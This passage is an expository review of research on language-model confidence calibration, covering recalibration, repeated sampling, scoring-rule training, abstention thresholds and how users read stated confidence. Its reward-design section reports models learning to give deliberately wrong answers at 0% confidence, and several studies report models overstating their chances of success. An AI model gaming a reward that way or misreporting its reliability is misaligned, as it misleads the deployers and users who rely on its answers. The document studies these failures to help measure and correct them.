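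A correction fitted to one set of tasks stops working when the tasks change. Because of the hard-easy effect, a model may state about 95% confidence on both hard and easy tasks. If it is right 50% of the time on the hard tasks, a correction fitted to them turns 95% into 50%. If it is right 90% of the time on the easy tasks, that corrected number is 40 points too low for them. Changing the model version, prompt or reasoning setting can also make the correction inaccurate.

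Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, show that this problem can be large even for a correction that uses the question and answer, rather than only the stated number as a translation table does. They trained a second language model on marked answers to predict whether a 7-billion-parameter model's answers were right. Its predictions had an ECE of 0.07 on new questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, but an average of 0.24 on six other question sets. For a similar predictor trained on mathematics, the ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.33.

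### Ask several times

Agreement among repeated answers avoids stated confidence altogether, and it works best when the model's mistakes are scattered.

Suppose the rules of a card game let players discard any card below seven, and a model is asked whether a player may discard a seven. The correct answer is "no". If the model makes occasional mistakes, it might answer "no" seven times out of ten, and the agreement of 0.7 is a useful sign of doubt. But if it misreads "below seven" as "seven or below", it answers "yes" all ten times, giving the wrong answer an agreement of 1, and further samples repeat the misreading. Rewording the rule between samples is a better test, since Dong and colleagues found that changing a prompt exposed failures that repetition missed.

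Repeated sampling also takes a lot of compute with a reasoning model, which may write thousands of tokens before each answer, and extra samples soon add little. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) found that 100 samples from the small model Qwen3 8B gave barely better confidence estimates on trivia than ten did.

Another tested method can expose doubt even when every sample gives the same answer. The model lists alternative answers and rates its confidence in each one in a separate request. If the ratings add up to more than 100%, the evaluator divides the confidence in the chosen answer by the total. In the card game, a model might give "yes" 90% and "no" 60%, so the corrected confidence in "yes" is 90/150, or 60%. The requests are separate because a model that sees all the options together can make its ratings add up to 100%,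 which hides the conflict.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared these methods on SimpleQA, using only the text of the replies. Each method could use about ten samples or alternatives. The last method averaged two scores, the agreement among five answers and the corrected confidence from five alternatives.

| Signal | GPT-4.1: ECE | GPT-4.1: AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash: ECE | Gemini 2.5 Flash: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
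| Stated confidence in the best of several guesses | 0.338 | 0.632 | 0.535 | 0.566 |
| Agreement | 0.220 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.748 |
| Stated confidence divided by the total | 0.213 | 0.607 | 0.208 | 0.595 |
| Average of agreement and divided confidence | 0.161 | 0.605 | 0.079 | 0.697 |

The average had the lowest ECE for both models, but agreement alone was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Agreement is therefore the better choice for picking out doubtful answers to review. Someone who needs a probability could use the average, or recalibrate the agreement figures on marked answers. These results come from factual questions with short answers.

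### Train the model to state better numbers

Unlike recalibration, training can improve how answers are ranked by confidence, because the model learns to give different numbers to answers that used to get the same one. Most training methods use a proper scoring rule, a penalty that is lowest on average when stated confidence equals the real chance of being right.

The Brier score is such a rule. Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *c*. The penalty is (1 − *c*)² if the answer is right and *c*² if it is wrong, so the average penalty is:

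*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The second term, *p*(1 − *p*), does not depend on the stated number. The first term is zero only when *c* equals *p*, so the average penalty is lowest when the stated number is the actual chance of being right. If the answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% and about 0.36 for stating 95%.

Squaring the difference between confidence and outcome is essential. If the penalty were the absolute difference, its average would be *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*c*, where *p* is the chance of being right and *c* is the stated confidence. With a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty would be 0.48 for stating 60% and only 0.40 for stating 100%. Training would therefore teach the model to state 100% whenever it was more likely to be right than wrong.

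Li, Wu and colleagues (*ConfTuner*, 2025) applied the Brier score directly to the numbers a model can state. After each answer, they read the probability the model gave to every confidence from 0 to 100. The penalty was the average squared error of these numbers, each weighted by its probability. They trained three small models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions. The table shows averages over HotpotQA and four other question sets.

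| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

The gains were uneven. On school mathematics, Qwen's ECE stayed at 0.13.

A user can't run this kind of training on a closed commercial model, but a small open model can learn to rate the closed model's answers. Li and colleagues trained Llama to do this for GPT-4o. Llama's ratings had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own ratings. Discrimination improved less, with AUROC rising from 0.595 to 0.628.

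### Rewards that teach wrong answers

Reinforcement learning can train the answers and the confidence together, but a badly chosen reward can ruin the answers. If the reward depends only on the Brier score, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues prevent this by giving one point for a right answer and subtracting the squared error of the confidence. If the stated confidence equals the answer's probability *p* of being right, the average score is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model scores highest on average by giving the answer most likely to be right.

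Weighting the squared error too heavily can make a deliberately wrong answer the better choice. If the reward subtracts twice the squared error, its average is *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below 50%. On such questions, the model would do better to give a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns zero.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports both failures. The table gives the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after training on a version of HotpotQA with some documents removed.

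| Reward | Average with honest confidence | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | *p* | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier score only | −*p*(1 − *p*) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | *p*² | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | *p*(2*p* − 1) | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the formula predicts. The same reward left accuracy almost unchanged on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to nearly zero on another.

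Damani and colleagues found that training with the balanced reward gave much better calibration than ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers, and almost the same accuracy. On HotpotQA, accuracy was 62.1% instead of 63.0%, ECE was 0.03 instead of 0.37, and AUROC was 0.69 instead of 0.50. On six other question sets, ECE was 0.21 instead of 0.46, a large improvement but still a large error. Telling the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

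### Teaching a model to use low numbers

A reward can teach a model only about numbers that the model states during training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three reasoning models of up to 8 billion parameters stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers. They also proved that training pushes a model towards or away from a number in proportion to how often the model states it, so a model that almost never states 20% gets almost no chance to learn when 20% is right.

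The reward used by Damani and colleagues didn't solve this problem for Qwen3 8B. Its ECE fell during training, but its AUROC didn't rise, because the model mostly moved between a few high numbers. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a training stage before the reinforcement learning. They drew 50 answers to each question and labelled each answer with the average of two figures: the share of the 50 that were right, and 100% if the answer itself was right or 0% if it was wrong. If 30 of the 50 were right, for example, a right answer got a label of 80% and a wrong one 30%. They chose equal numbers of examples for every label, so that the training covered the whole scale. For wrong answers, they trained the model only on the number to state, so it didn't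 learn to imitate the reasoning.

Adding this stage lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other questions. AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863 on mathematics and from 0.694 to 0.713 on other questions, and accuracy rose slightly. The stage also improved average ECE and AUROC with four other reward methods.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) shows what can happen when the low numbers are missing. Cacioli tested whether Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, could learn to state how often it would get a question right. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and turned the number of right answers into a label, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

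Cacioli preregistered a plan to train only on questions where the most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers. This removed 893 questions, including most of those with low confidence labels, so nearly all the remaining examples taught high confidence. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 on new trivia questions, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the planned experiment ended there.

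In a second, unplanned experiment, Cacioli put the 893 questions back, and AUROC rose to 0.774. With randomly shuffled labels it was 0.501, so the improvement depended on correct labels. But the model now stated almost only 5% or 95% confidence. Its answers were right 22% of the time at 5% and 77% of the time at 95%. Recalibration could correct both numbers but couldn't restore the model's accuracy, which had fallen to 49.7% after this training. On exam questions, which weren't in the training set, AUROC rose from 0.535 to only 0.616.

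Cacioli also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the number of samples, out of ten, that match the answer key. This figure doesn't show how well agreement among the samples performs, and a user without the key can't calculate the count.

The models in these five training studies have between about 2 and 8 billion parameters, and the tests cover trivia, reading, mathematics and general reasoning. So the results don't show how well the methods work on the largest models, or whether the training carries over to rules such as a word limit or a banned letter. Developers could train on such rules directly, since a program can check any number of examples with little computation. But anyone who has that program can also run it on the finished reply, and then doesn't need the stated confidence.

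## When to let a system act on its own confidence

Suppose a company uses a language model to decide whether refund requests meet its rules. If the model's stated confidence is above a threshold, the system acts on the answer automatically. Otherwise, it passes the case to an employee. The best threshold depends on how much the company gains from a correct action and loses from a wrong one.

### The break-even point

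Let *B* be the gain from a right action and *C* the loss from a wrong one, both compared with passing the case to a person. If an action has probability *p* of being right, the average gain from acting is:

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

The system should act when this is above zero, which means when:

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

If a right action saves $2 of staff time and a wrong one costs $18 to fix, the confidence threshold for acting is 18/(18 + 2), or 90%. Only the ratio of the two amounts matters, so a saving of $20 and a cost of $180 give the same threshold. If a mistake cost $198 instead of $18, the threshold would be 99%. The rule isn't specific to language models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) credits it to a 1970 paper by Chow.

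The formula requires the actual probability of being right, and stated confidence can be a poor substitute. In the earlier example of 100 answers, the model stated 95% confidence for 70 of them. If that figure were accurate, acting on each of the 70 would gain an average of 0.95 × $2 − 0.05 × $18 = $1, or $70 in total. In fact, 35 were right and 35 were wrong, so the company would gain $70 from the right answers and lose $630 on the wrong ones, a net loss of $560.

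A higher threshold can offset some overconfidence, as it did for the models in Louapre's Eleusis test that waited for 80% or 90% confidence when 67% was enough. It can't help in this example, because the model never stated more than 95% confidence. After recalibration, 95% becomes 50%, so no answer reaches the threshold and the company should pass every case to a person. That avoids the loss, but the company saves nothing through automation unless it can identify a group of answers that are right more than 90% of the time.

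### What a wrong answer can cost

A mistake can cost a company more than the sum in dispute. An example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked two flights for a total of $1,630.36 and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy, explained on a page linked from the chatbot's reply, didn't allow applications after travel.

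Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. The tribunal rejected both arguments and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and tribunal fees, for a total of $812.02.

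For a similar mistake, *C* would include the whole $812.02 and the staff time spent on months of emails and a tribunal case. The ruling is a reason not to set *C* low on the assumption that customers will follow a link and catch the error themselves. It isn't evidence about overconfidence, because it contains no confidence figure and doesn't establish what kind of chatbot Air Canada used.

### Whether a model can predict its own failures

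If a model could tell in advance which tasks it would fail, a company could send those straight to a person. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this by having models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems before trying it. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be a very costly mistake. Every model still overestimated how many problems it would solve, although most were better than chance at distinguishing the problems they would solve from those they wouldn't.

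The researchers then offered each model nine paid contracts in a row. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1, so the break-even probability was 50%. They chose the problems so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the ones it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

The models had the results of their earlier contracts, but all of them still predicted that they would succeed more than half the time. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had reduced its acceptance rate to about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and roughly broke even. Sonnet earned more because it became more cautious and declined contracts to which it gave a lower chance of success. Its estimates separated solvable problems from unsolvable ones no better than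 before.

Both experiments ran with reasoning switched off, since a reasoning model could have solved the problem before giving its estimate. In a third experiment, models worked on 499 longer software repairs, with up to 70 commands each, and gave a new estimate after every command. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

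*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in newer models on 100 difficult software tasks. One copy of a model wrote the code, and another estimated the chance that it would work. The second copy estimated this before the work began, after reviewing the finished code, or after being prompted to look for bugs in it.

| Model | Tasks solved | Predicted before | Predicted after review | Predicted after looking for bugs |
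|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Gemini 3 Pro's average predicted chance of success was 99%, but it succeeded on 22 of the 100 tasks. If a company gained $2 from each success and lost $18 from each failure, and relied on that average to let the model attempt every task, it would gain $44 and lose $1,404.

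Looking for bugs made the predictions less overconfident, but it lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence about equally on working and faulty code. Recalibration could have done the same with less computation. The other two models' confidence fell more on faulty code, although with only 100 tasks this could be chance. Mid-task estimates were no more dependable. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell at least as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. A company that stopped work whenever confidence dropped would have stopped many attempts that would have succeeded.

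Earlier chatbots could be badly wrong about their performance even after finishing a task. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a 2025 study by Trent Cash and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, based on data collected over two years. People and chatbots tried to identify 20 hand-drawn sketches. Gemini predicted it would get about 10 right, got fewer than one right on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got 14.4. People typically lowered their estimates after doing worse than they expected.

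Gemini's result was extreme even then, since ChatGPT identified 12.5 sketches, about as many as people did. *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024) found that ChatGPT was well calibrated when predicting American football games, but that its confidence, like people's, was a poor guide to which predictions would be right.

A model's judgement of what it can do may also depend on superficial details. In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale had four models from 2024 and 2025 write technical problems that they judged they could solve. Kale then replaced some terms, translated the instructions and changed the numbers by about 15%. The models labelled between 46% and 79% of the altered problems as beyond their abilities, although experts had checked that these were still solvable.

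Training on outcomes can improve such predictions. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small Qwen model that carries out household tasks in a text-based game. At each step the model estimated its probability of eventually succeeding, and the training rewarded estimates that matched the final result. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the model completed as many tasks as before. From the first step, its estimates helped identify which tasks it was likely to fail, but they were much worse at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. Such estimates are therefore more useful for deciding which tasks to hand off than for deciding when to abandon an attempt.

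### Whether decisions follow confidence

A company could tell the model to answer only when it is sure enough, instead of applying the threshold itself. For this to work, the model must decline when its confidence is low, and it must decline more often when mistakes are more serious. There is much better evidence that models do the first than that they do the second.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and measured its confidence in its answers. They mostly measured confidence as token probability, adjusted using other questions. When they repeated the questions with a fifth option, to decline, GPT-4o declined 57% of them and was more likely to decline when its earlier confidence was lower. In all four models they analysed, including stated confidence improved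 predictions of when the model would decline, even though stated confidence predicted correctness less well than token probability did.

To test whether confidence causes the decision, the researchers altered the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They measured how its activity differed between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted this difference while it chose an option. Gemma declined 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence and 7.0% when they raised it. However, they defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining. The change may therefore have acted partly on the tendency to decline directly, which would make the large effect less surprising.

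In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer. A right answer earned one point, declining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. By the formula above, a model should answer only above 91% confidence when the penalty is 10 points, and only above 99% when it is 100. But the models answered almost everything at every penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

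The researchers themselves then applied the correct threshold to the models' stated confidence. The table gives results for four of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are scaled to be comparable across penalties, and declining every question would score zero.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score when the model decides | Score with the threshold applied outside |
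|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 94% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

Applying the threshold outside the model improved the score in every case, but every score was still worse than that for declining everything. Stated confidence was too high, so too many wrong answers passed the threshold.

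The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kumaran and colleagues mainly compared different questions under the same instructions, while Wang and colleagues compared the same questions under different penalties. A model can decline the questions it is least confident about and still use the same confidence threshold whatever the penalty for a mistake. The contracts experiment by Barkan and colleagues is consistent with this. They could predict nearly all of each model's decisions from a threshold on its stated confidence, but a mistake always cost $1, so the experiment didn't test whether the threshold changes with the penalty. Each model also wrote its estimate immediately before its decision, which may have made the two more consistent.

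The studies disagree about whether instructions can move the cut-off. In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told models to decline if their confidence was below a given threshold, from 0% to 100%. The models declined more often as the threshold rose, but they didn't follow it closely. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it was already as likely to decline as to answer at 46%. Gemma rarely declined with the original prompt, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best.

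One difference is that these models were given the threshold, whereas those in the penalty experiment had to work it out. Models can fail even when working it out is trivial. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), one test gave no points for a right answer and deducted one for a wrong answer, so declining was always best. The models declined only 6% to 42% of the questions.

Moon separated the effects of the threshold and the wording, using 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised that rate to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Even when Moon told the models the probability that an answer was right, their choices barely changed with the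 threshold. A model that often declines may therefore be reacting to the wording and ignoring the threshold.

Larger models may do better. Moon cites a test by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models declined more often as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, however, all four scored worse than if they had declined everything. Until a model passes such a test on the company's own cases, it is safer to have ordinary software compare the model's confidence with the threshold.

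### A score based on decisions

ECE doesn't show how much a system would lose by acting on its stated confidence. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Behavioral Alignment Score to measure this. The score assumes the system acts whenever its stated confidence *s* is at least a threshold *t*, and otherwise passes the case on. A right action scores 1, passing the case on scores 0, and a wrong action loses *t*/(1 − *t*), so acting breaks even when the probability of being right is *t*.

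Deployers have different thresholds, so the score averages the results over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The system acts only at thresholds up to *s*, which gives these scores for each answer:

- If the answer is right, the score is *s*.
- If the answer is wrong, the score is −∫₀ˢ *t*/(1 − *t*) d*t*, which equals *s* + ln(1 − *s*).

BAS is the mean score over all answers. Higher is better, and the maximum is 1. A wrong answer scores −0.32 at 60% confidence, −2.05 at 95% and −3.62 at 99%.

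Suppose two models are each right on 89 of 100 answers. One always states 99% confidence and the other always states 79%, so both have an ECE of 0.10. The overconfident model has a BAS of 0.48 and the underconfident one 0.62, because overconfidence makes a system act when mistakes do the most harm. If either model always stated 89%, it would score 0.65. Like the Brier score, BAS is a proper scoring rule, and it rewards higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones.

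Wu and colleagues tested 12 models, several of them now old. On competition mathematics, GPT-4o got 11.7% right and had a BAS of −5.06, while GPT-oss got 75.0% right and had a BAS of 0.57. Every model had a negative BAS on SimpleQA's hard factual questions, so on average over all thresholds, passing every case on would have been better than acting on the models' stated confidence. Recalibration or asking for several candidate answers could improve the scores.

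A single wrong answer stated at 100% confidence makes a model's BAS negative infinity, so an evaluator has to replace 100% with a lower number. A wrong answer then scores −3.62 if the replacement is 99% and −5.91 if it is 99.9%. The standard version of BAS gives every threshold equal weight, while a company usually has one threshold in mind. BAS is therefore most useful for comparing models before the stakes are known. A company that knows its *B* and *C* can calculate the gain or loss in dollars from its own marked answers.

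### Setting the threshold and keeping it current

A company needs marked answers to set a threshold, but even a few can help. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) reports that thresholds on the models' internal scores, chosen from 20 marked answers, gave much better results than never declining. But never declining is easy to beat when a model makes many mistakes. For one of Moon's models, at a break-even point of 75%, the standard to beat was declining everything. A threshold based on 200 marked answers beat it, but one based on 100 did not.

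The threshold, like any recalibration, can become wrong when the task changes. When Moon recalibrated models on one set of trivia questions and applied the recalibration to a harder set, the models did worse than if they had declined every question. A company's threshold could also become wrong if the company adds a product or changes its refund rules.

The following procedure sets the threshold from observed accuracy and keeps it up to date:

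1. **Log every case.** Record the model's answer, its stated confidence and whether the system acted or passed the case on. Also record the model version, the prompt and the reasoning setting.

2. **Mark a random sample.** Draw it from all cases, including those the system passed on. Complaints are a poor substitute, because customers have little reason to report a mistake in their favour. The people marking the answers shouldn't see the stated confidence, which could influence them.

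3. **Set the threshold on observed accuracy.** Calculate accuracy separately for each stated level, and let the system act at a level only if the lower end of the margin of error is above *C*/(*B* + *C*). With a break-even point of 90%, 95 right answers out of 100 are just enough, because the margin is about 4 points. If the observed accuracy is 93%, it takes about 290 marked answers to be equally sure. If no level qualifies, a person should handle every case.

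4. **Start again after each model update.** Have the new model answer in the background while staff decide the cases, then mark a sample of its answers and recalculate the threshold. Do the same after a change to the prompt, the reasoning setting or the kind of case.

5. **Keep marking while the system runs.** Check a smaller random sample every week or month, and stop automatic action at any confidence level where accuracy falls below the break-even point. Use separate thresholds for cases with different stakes. At a break-even point of 99%, even 300 right answers in a row are only just enough evidence, because a model with exactly 99% accuracy would produce such a run about 5% of the time.

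## How people read a chatbot's confidence

A company can log a model's stated confidence and compare it with a threshold, but someone who asks a chatbot whether a refund is allowed usually sees no number. They have to judge the answer by its tone, which training may have made more confident than it should be.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used chatbots at least once a month. Looking things up online was one of the most common ways they checked an answer, and asking for a confidence rating was one of the two least common. But 79% thought it was important to know when a chatbot isn't confident about health or medical advice.

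A chatbot's tone is a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on people's ratings of phrases such as "probably" and "I guess", then used it to score how confident chatbots' replies sounded. The table gives results for GPT-5 mini, averaged over three sets of factual questions.

| Signal | ECE | AUROC |
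|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wording | 0.343 | 0.623 |
| Wording when told to hedge if unsure | 0.261 | 0.692 |
| Stated number | 0.313 | 0.779 |
| Agreement in meaning among repeated answers | 0.168 | 0.747 |

The stated number separated right answers from wrong ones much better than ordinary wording did, but it was almost as badly calibrated. A user who asks for a number therefore learns something about which answers to doubt, but can't treat the number as the actual chance that an answer is right.

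### What readers can tell from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge a model's answers from its explanations in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with explanations but no confidence figure, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 for MMLU exam questions, and from GPT-4o mini for trivia questions. The researchers compared the readers' estimates with each model's internal confidence, measured as token probability.

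| Model | AUROC of internal confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached the readers. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better than others at judging answers about it.

Readers also overestimated the two models' accuracy on the exam questions, which was 50% to 55%. This was probably partly because the researchers picked questions to cover low and high internal confidence about equally, so the set had more low-confidence answers than a typical one. Readers who expected the models' usual accuracy would have overestimated their accuracy on this set.

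In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations that began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some contained only that phrase and the answer, while the long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words. Readers thought an answer was more likely to be correct when the wording was more confident, and also when the explanation was longer. The extra length didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones, as the AUROC of their estimates was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the phrase alone.

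Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. These estimates by readers were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that matching wording to the model's confidence would help readers, although the researchers selected the ratings afterwards and didn't run a new test.

Matched wording improved participants' estimates, but it didn't make their own answers to the exam questions more accurate. Most people lacked the knowledge to improve on the model's answers. When they rejected one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A rule-following task is more favourable because a reader who has the rule can check a doubtful answer against it.

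### Wrong advice without a number

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on how 3,132 people responded when an AI's advice was wrong. Participants saw six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, would get nearly all of them wrong. The results therefore don't measure how often chatbots make mistakes.

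| Result, with no money at stake | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" or no answer (second experiment) | 44% | 3% |
| Correct answers (experiments 3 to 5 combined) | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Average confidence from 0 to 100 (third experiment) | 29.6 | 75.9 |

Much of the fall in accuracy follows from the design, since anyone who accepts wrong advice gives a wrong answer. But the people with AI attempted more questions and still got fewer right, so some of them must have wrongly answered questions they would have got right without it. The share of "I don't know" answers fell in all five experiments. In the last one, where the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, the share fell from 35% to 1%.

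In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Those who could choose whether to see the advice asked for it less often when money was at stake. Accuracy with AI rose from 7–11% to 14–17%, still well below accuracy without AI. Participants declined to answer at most 8% of the questions.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants weren't sensibly relying on a good tool, because the chatbot's advice was wrong. But participants had little way of knowing it was wrong. Someone whose usual chatbot is good at film questions might reasonably have trusted this one, and the researchers found that several stronger models often answered all but the hardest question correctly. How people would behave with an AI that is usually right remains untested.

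A short, plausible answer with no percentage was enough to raise users' confidence, so leaving out the percentage does not by itself keep them cautious.

### What people think a percentage means

Before their survey, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29 about confidence ratings. Some understood a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the reply that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had "double-checked" the answer. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Eight people are too few to show how common each reading is, but someone who thinks "85%" means the chatbot has checked its answer has less reason to verify it themselves.

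The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each participant saw a screenshot of one chatbot reply, right or wrong, about houseplant care, a physics calculation or a drug dose. Some replies had no confidence rating. The others had a high or low one, shown as a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence with sources. Participants rated the reply's accuracy from 1 to 5 before learning whether it was right.

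Replies with a high confidence rating scored 3.77 on average, and those with a low rating scored 3.62. Right and wrong replies also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, respectively. The confidence rating therefore influenced people about as much as correctness did, and neither influenced them much. One wrong reply multiplied force by mass to find acceleration instead of dividing, so readers could have caught the error by checking the formula.

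Once participants learned whether the reply was right, the type of indicator made no detectable difference to their trust. On a five-point scale, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points after a right reply and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. It fell most after wrong replies with a high rating, which Warren and colleagues attribute to broken expectations. The larger fall may be partly because a high rating also improved first impressions, so trust had further to fall.

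The experiment can't show how much a reliable rating would help, because the researchers assigned high and low ratings regardless of whether the reply was right. Participants also saw only one screenshot and had no decision to make. People who use a chatbot every day might learn to ignore ratings that are often wrong or rely on ones that are usually right.

### Answers that change from day to day

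Readers also can't tell from a single reply how stable the answer is. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the repeated answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate and reliable, but in a handful of cases a chatbot clearly gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

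Several chatbots also presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout the country, and some gave outdated information as current. A reader in Scotland may not realize that a confidently stated rule applies only in England.

The report covers 22 questions, too few to establish how often answers change. But it illustrates a problem for anyone who asks only once. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer on Sunday and the right one on Monday, and states both as plain fact, someone who asked on Sunday has no sign that the answer was wrong.

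### Whether to show users a number

Showing a number could help users because they already infer confidence from tone and length, and a number can be more informative than either. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study adjusted their estimates when the wording expressed doubt, but GPT-5 mini's stated numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better than its wording did. A calibrated number would also let users weigh the chance that an answer is wrong against the consequences of a mistake.

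The argument against chatbots stating their confidence is that most stated confidence isn't calibrated. If a model states 95% confidence but is right 60% of the time, people will trust its wrong answers more than they should, especially if they think the number means the answer has been checked.

A confidence figure that is nearly always high also gives users little information. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right and states 95% confidence in 93 of the 100. Even if the other seven are all wrong, only 60 of the 93 are right, or about 65%. A user who knows the model is right 60% of the time can therefore raise that estimate to at most about 65% on seeing "95%". A lower figure could be much more informative, since those seven answers might all be wrong.

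Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a reply made people rely on it less when it was wrong, but also made them reject more correct answers.

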